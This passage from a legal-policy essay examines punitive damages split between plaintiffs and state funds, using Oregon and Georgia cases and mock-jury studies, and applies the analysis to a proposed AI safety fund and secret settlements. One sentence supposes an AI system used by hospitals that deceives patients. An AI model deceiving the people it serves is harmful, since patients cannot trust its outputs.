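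There are no reliable totals for what the funds have received. Illinois received two small payments in 16 years, and Georgia received one payment in 35. This may be because defendants settle before the state can collect, but the low counts don't prove it, since punitive damages are uncommon to begin with. *Determining Punitive Damages* (Robbennolt, 2002) reviews evidence from actual cases and concludes that the popular picture of runaway awards is wrong. A legislature therefore shouldn't plan an AI safety budget around money from verdicts, since decades could pass with no payment before a single one of $600 million.

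### What jurors do when they know about the split

In 1979 a couple named Honeywell chose a dining room set from an Oregon furniture store and took eight years to pay for it. The store then delivered a shopworn table and cheaper chairs. When the couple sued, the judge told the jurors that under Oregon law any punitive damages would first cover the couple's lawyer's fee, and the rest would be split equally between the couple and a fund for crime victims. The jury awarded $1,795 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages.

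In *Honeywell v. Sterling Furniture Co.* (1990), the Oregon Supreme Court ordered a new trial on punitive damages. The court thought that jurors who knew part of the award would go to a crime victims' fund might increase it to help those victims, rather than base it on how much punishment the furniture store needed. Jurors might also decide how much the couple suing the store should keep, then raise the award to cover everyone else's share. In the worked case, a jury that wanted the plaintiff to keep $800 million would have to award $3.2 billion if 75% went to others.

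Justice Unis agreed that the judge shouldn't have mentioned the split, but thought the mistake had done no harm. He pointed out that jurors already know people have to pay their lawyers, and that the judge had also told them to consider punishment and deterrence.

In Georgia, Franklin Ford sued a tire company after he was hurt when a car hit his family's stalled van. The jury had already awarded him $17 million in compensation when the judge explained that 75% of any punitive damages would go to the state. Ford's lawyer told the jurors that most of the money would be for "each and every citizen of this state", and added, "That's the joy of it." They awarded $25 million in punitive damages. In *Ford v. Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co* (1996), the Supreme Court of Georgia followed *Honeywell* and held that jurors shouldn't have heard about the split. The court also cited *Burke v. Deere*, in which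 a federal appeals court thought the size of an Iowa award showed that the jury was trying to redistribute money to people outside the case.

These verdicts can't show what the same juries would have awarded if nobody had told them who would receive the money. Experiments can test how the recipient affects jurors' decisions, and two studies don't support the idea that jurors are eager to fill public funds. In both, mock jurors read about a lawsuit and learned who would receive any punitive damages. In the first, they were slightly more likely to award punitive damages to the plaintiff than to the state treasury, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the second, they were more likely to award them to the plaintiff than to a group of state funds.

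The courts' view and the experimental findings could both be right. A juror may see less point in punishing a company for the treasury's benefit, but once she decides to, she may raise the award so that the plaintiff gets enough. Jurors seem to adjust for what happens to the money. In research described by the American Accounting Association, jurors who learned that companies can deduct punitive damages from their taxes awarded more, but only against companies that already paid tax at a low rate.

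Jurors might also prefer an AI safety fund to a treasury, because the developer would have endangered them too and the fund would spend the money on making them safer. It could be difficult to keep them from learning that the award would be split, since a law creating such a fund would probably get plenty of press coverage.

A statute that set a fixed amount for each level of risk would reduce the jury's discretion, because jurors would decide how dangerous the system was but not the sum. A juror who liked the fund could still choose a higher level, though, and that could multiply the damages by a thousand. The scale would work better if jurors had to say which evidence persuaded them, so that a judge could check it.

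### The state's interest in the verdict

If a Georgia jury awarded the $800 million, the state's three-quarters share would be $600 million before legal costs, or about $55 for each resident. The jurors and the judge would be among those residents. In Oregon, part of the public's share goes to court facilities, so the court system that reviews punitive awards also benefits from them.

Georgia's supreme court said in the tire case that the legislature had not passed the 75% rule to raise revenue. But Daughety and Reinganum point out that the state had named revenue as one of its reasons when it defended the rule in federal court. A legislature that comes to rely on the money may also hesitate to cap awards that have become too large.

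The state can also have reasons to want less money. A jury ordered the truck manufacturer Freightliner to pay the German company MAN $850 million, including $350 million in punitive damages. Oregon had a claim to about $200 million of the punitive damages. Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Drops Punitive Damages Claim in Order to Save Jobs* (2009) reports that the state settled its claim to protect jobs. A state where a large AI developer employs people could face the same pressure, especially if the judgment threatened to bankrupt the developer.

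A national fund would weaken both temptations. $600 million shared among all Americans is less than $2 each, and no single state would have to choose between the money and a local employer. Congress might still want to protect a developer it considered important to the whole country.

### Closing the settlement gap

The simplest fix is to split settlements as well as verdicts. Suppose the fund took 75% of anything the plaintiff received above her $1 million in compensation. With the same odds and trial costs as before, she would refuse any settlement below $319 million, because she would have to give up most of it. The developer would still pay up to $420.5 million to settle. If they settled near the midpoint, at about $370 million, she would keep $93 million and the fund would get $277 million. The developer would pay almost as much as it would have without a split.

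Polinsky and Che suggest something similar for decoupled awards in general, but only if someone can monitor the settlements. Monitoring would be the hard part in an AI case, because the developer could disguise the payment as compensation, hire the plaintiff as a consultant, or pay her before she sued.

A statute could require developers to report every large payment to someone their system injured, and let the injured person sue despite any unreported agreement. A developer that paid in secret would then risk paying twice. The fund's claim should also begin when the plaintiff files her lawsuit, so that the parties can't escape it by settling between the verdict and the judgment.

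Secret settlements matter more when there are only a few plaintiffs. A defective heater may injure thousands of people, and if one of them settles quietly, another will probably take the case to trial. An AI near-miss might injure a hundred patients or only one. If the developer settled with all of them, no court would estimate the risk, and other hospitals might go on using a system that deceives patients. Plaintiffs who settle should therefore have to send their evidence to a regulator, even if the settlement amount stays private.

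A legislature could avoid most of this by giving the public's claim to a public authority from the start. The plaintiff could then settle her own $1 million claim whenever she liked, but not the public's $800 million claim. The developer might still offer to pay her to stay silent, so the law would have to void any promise not to talk to the authority.
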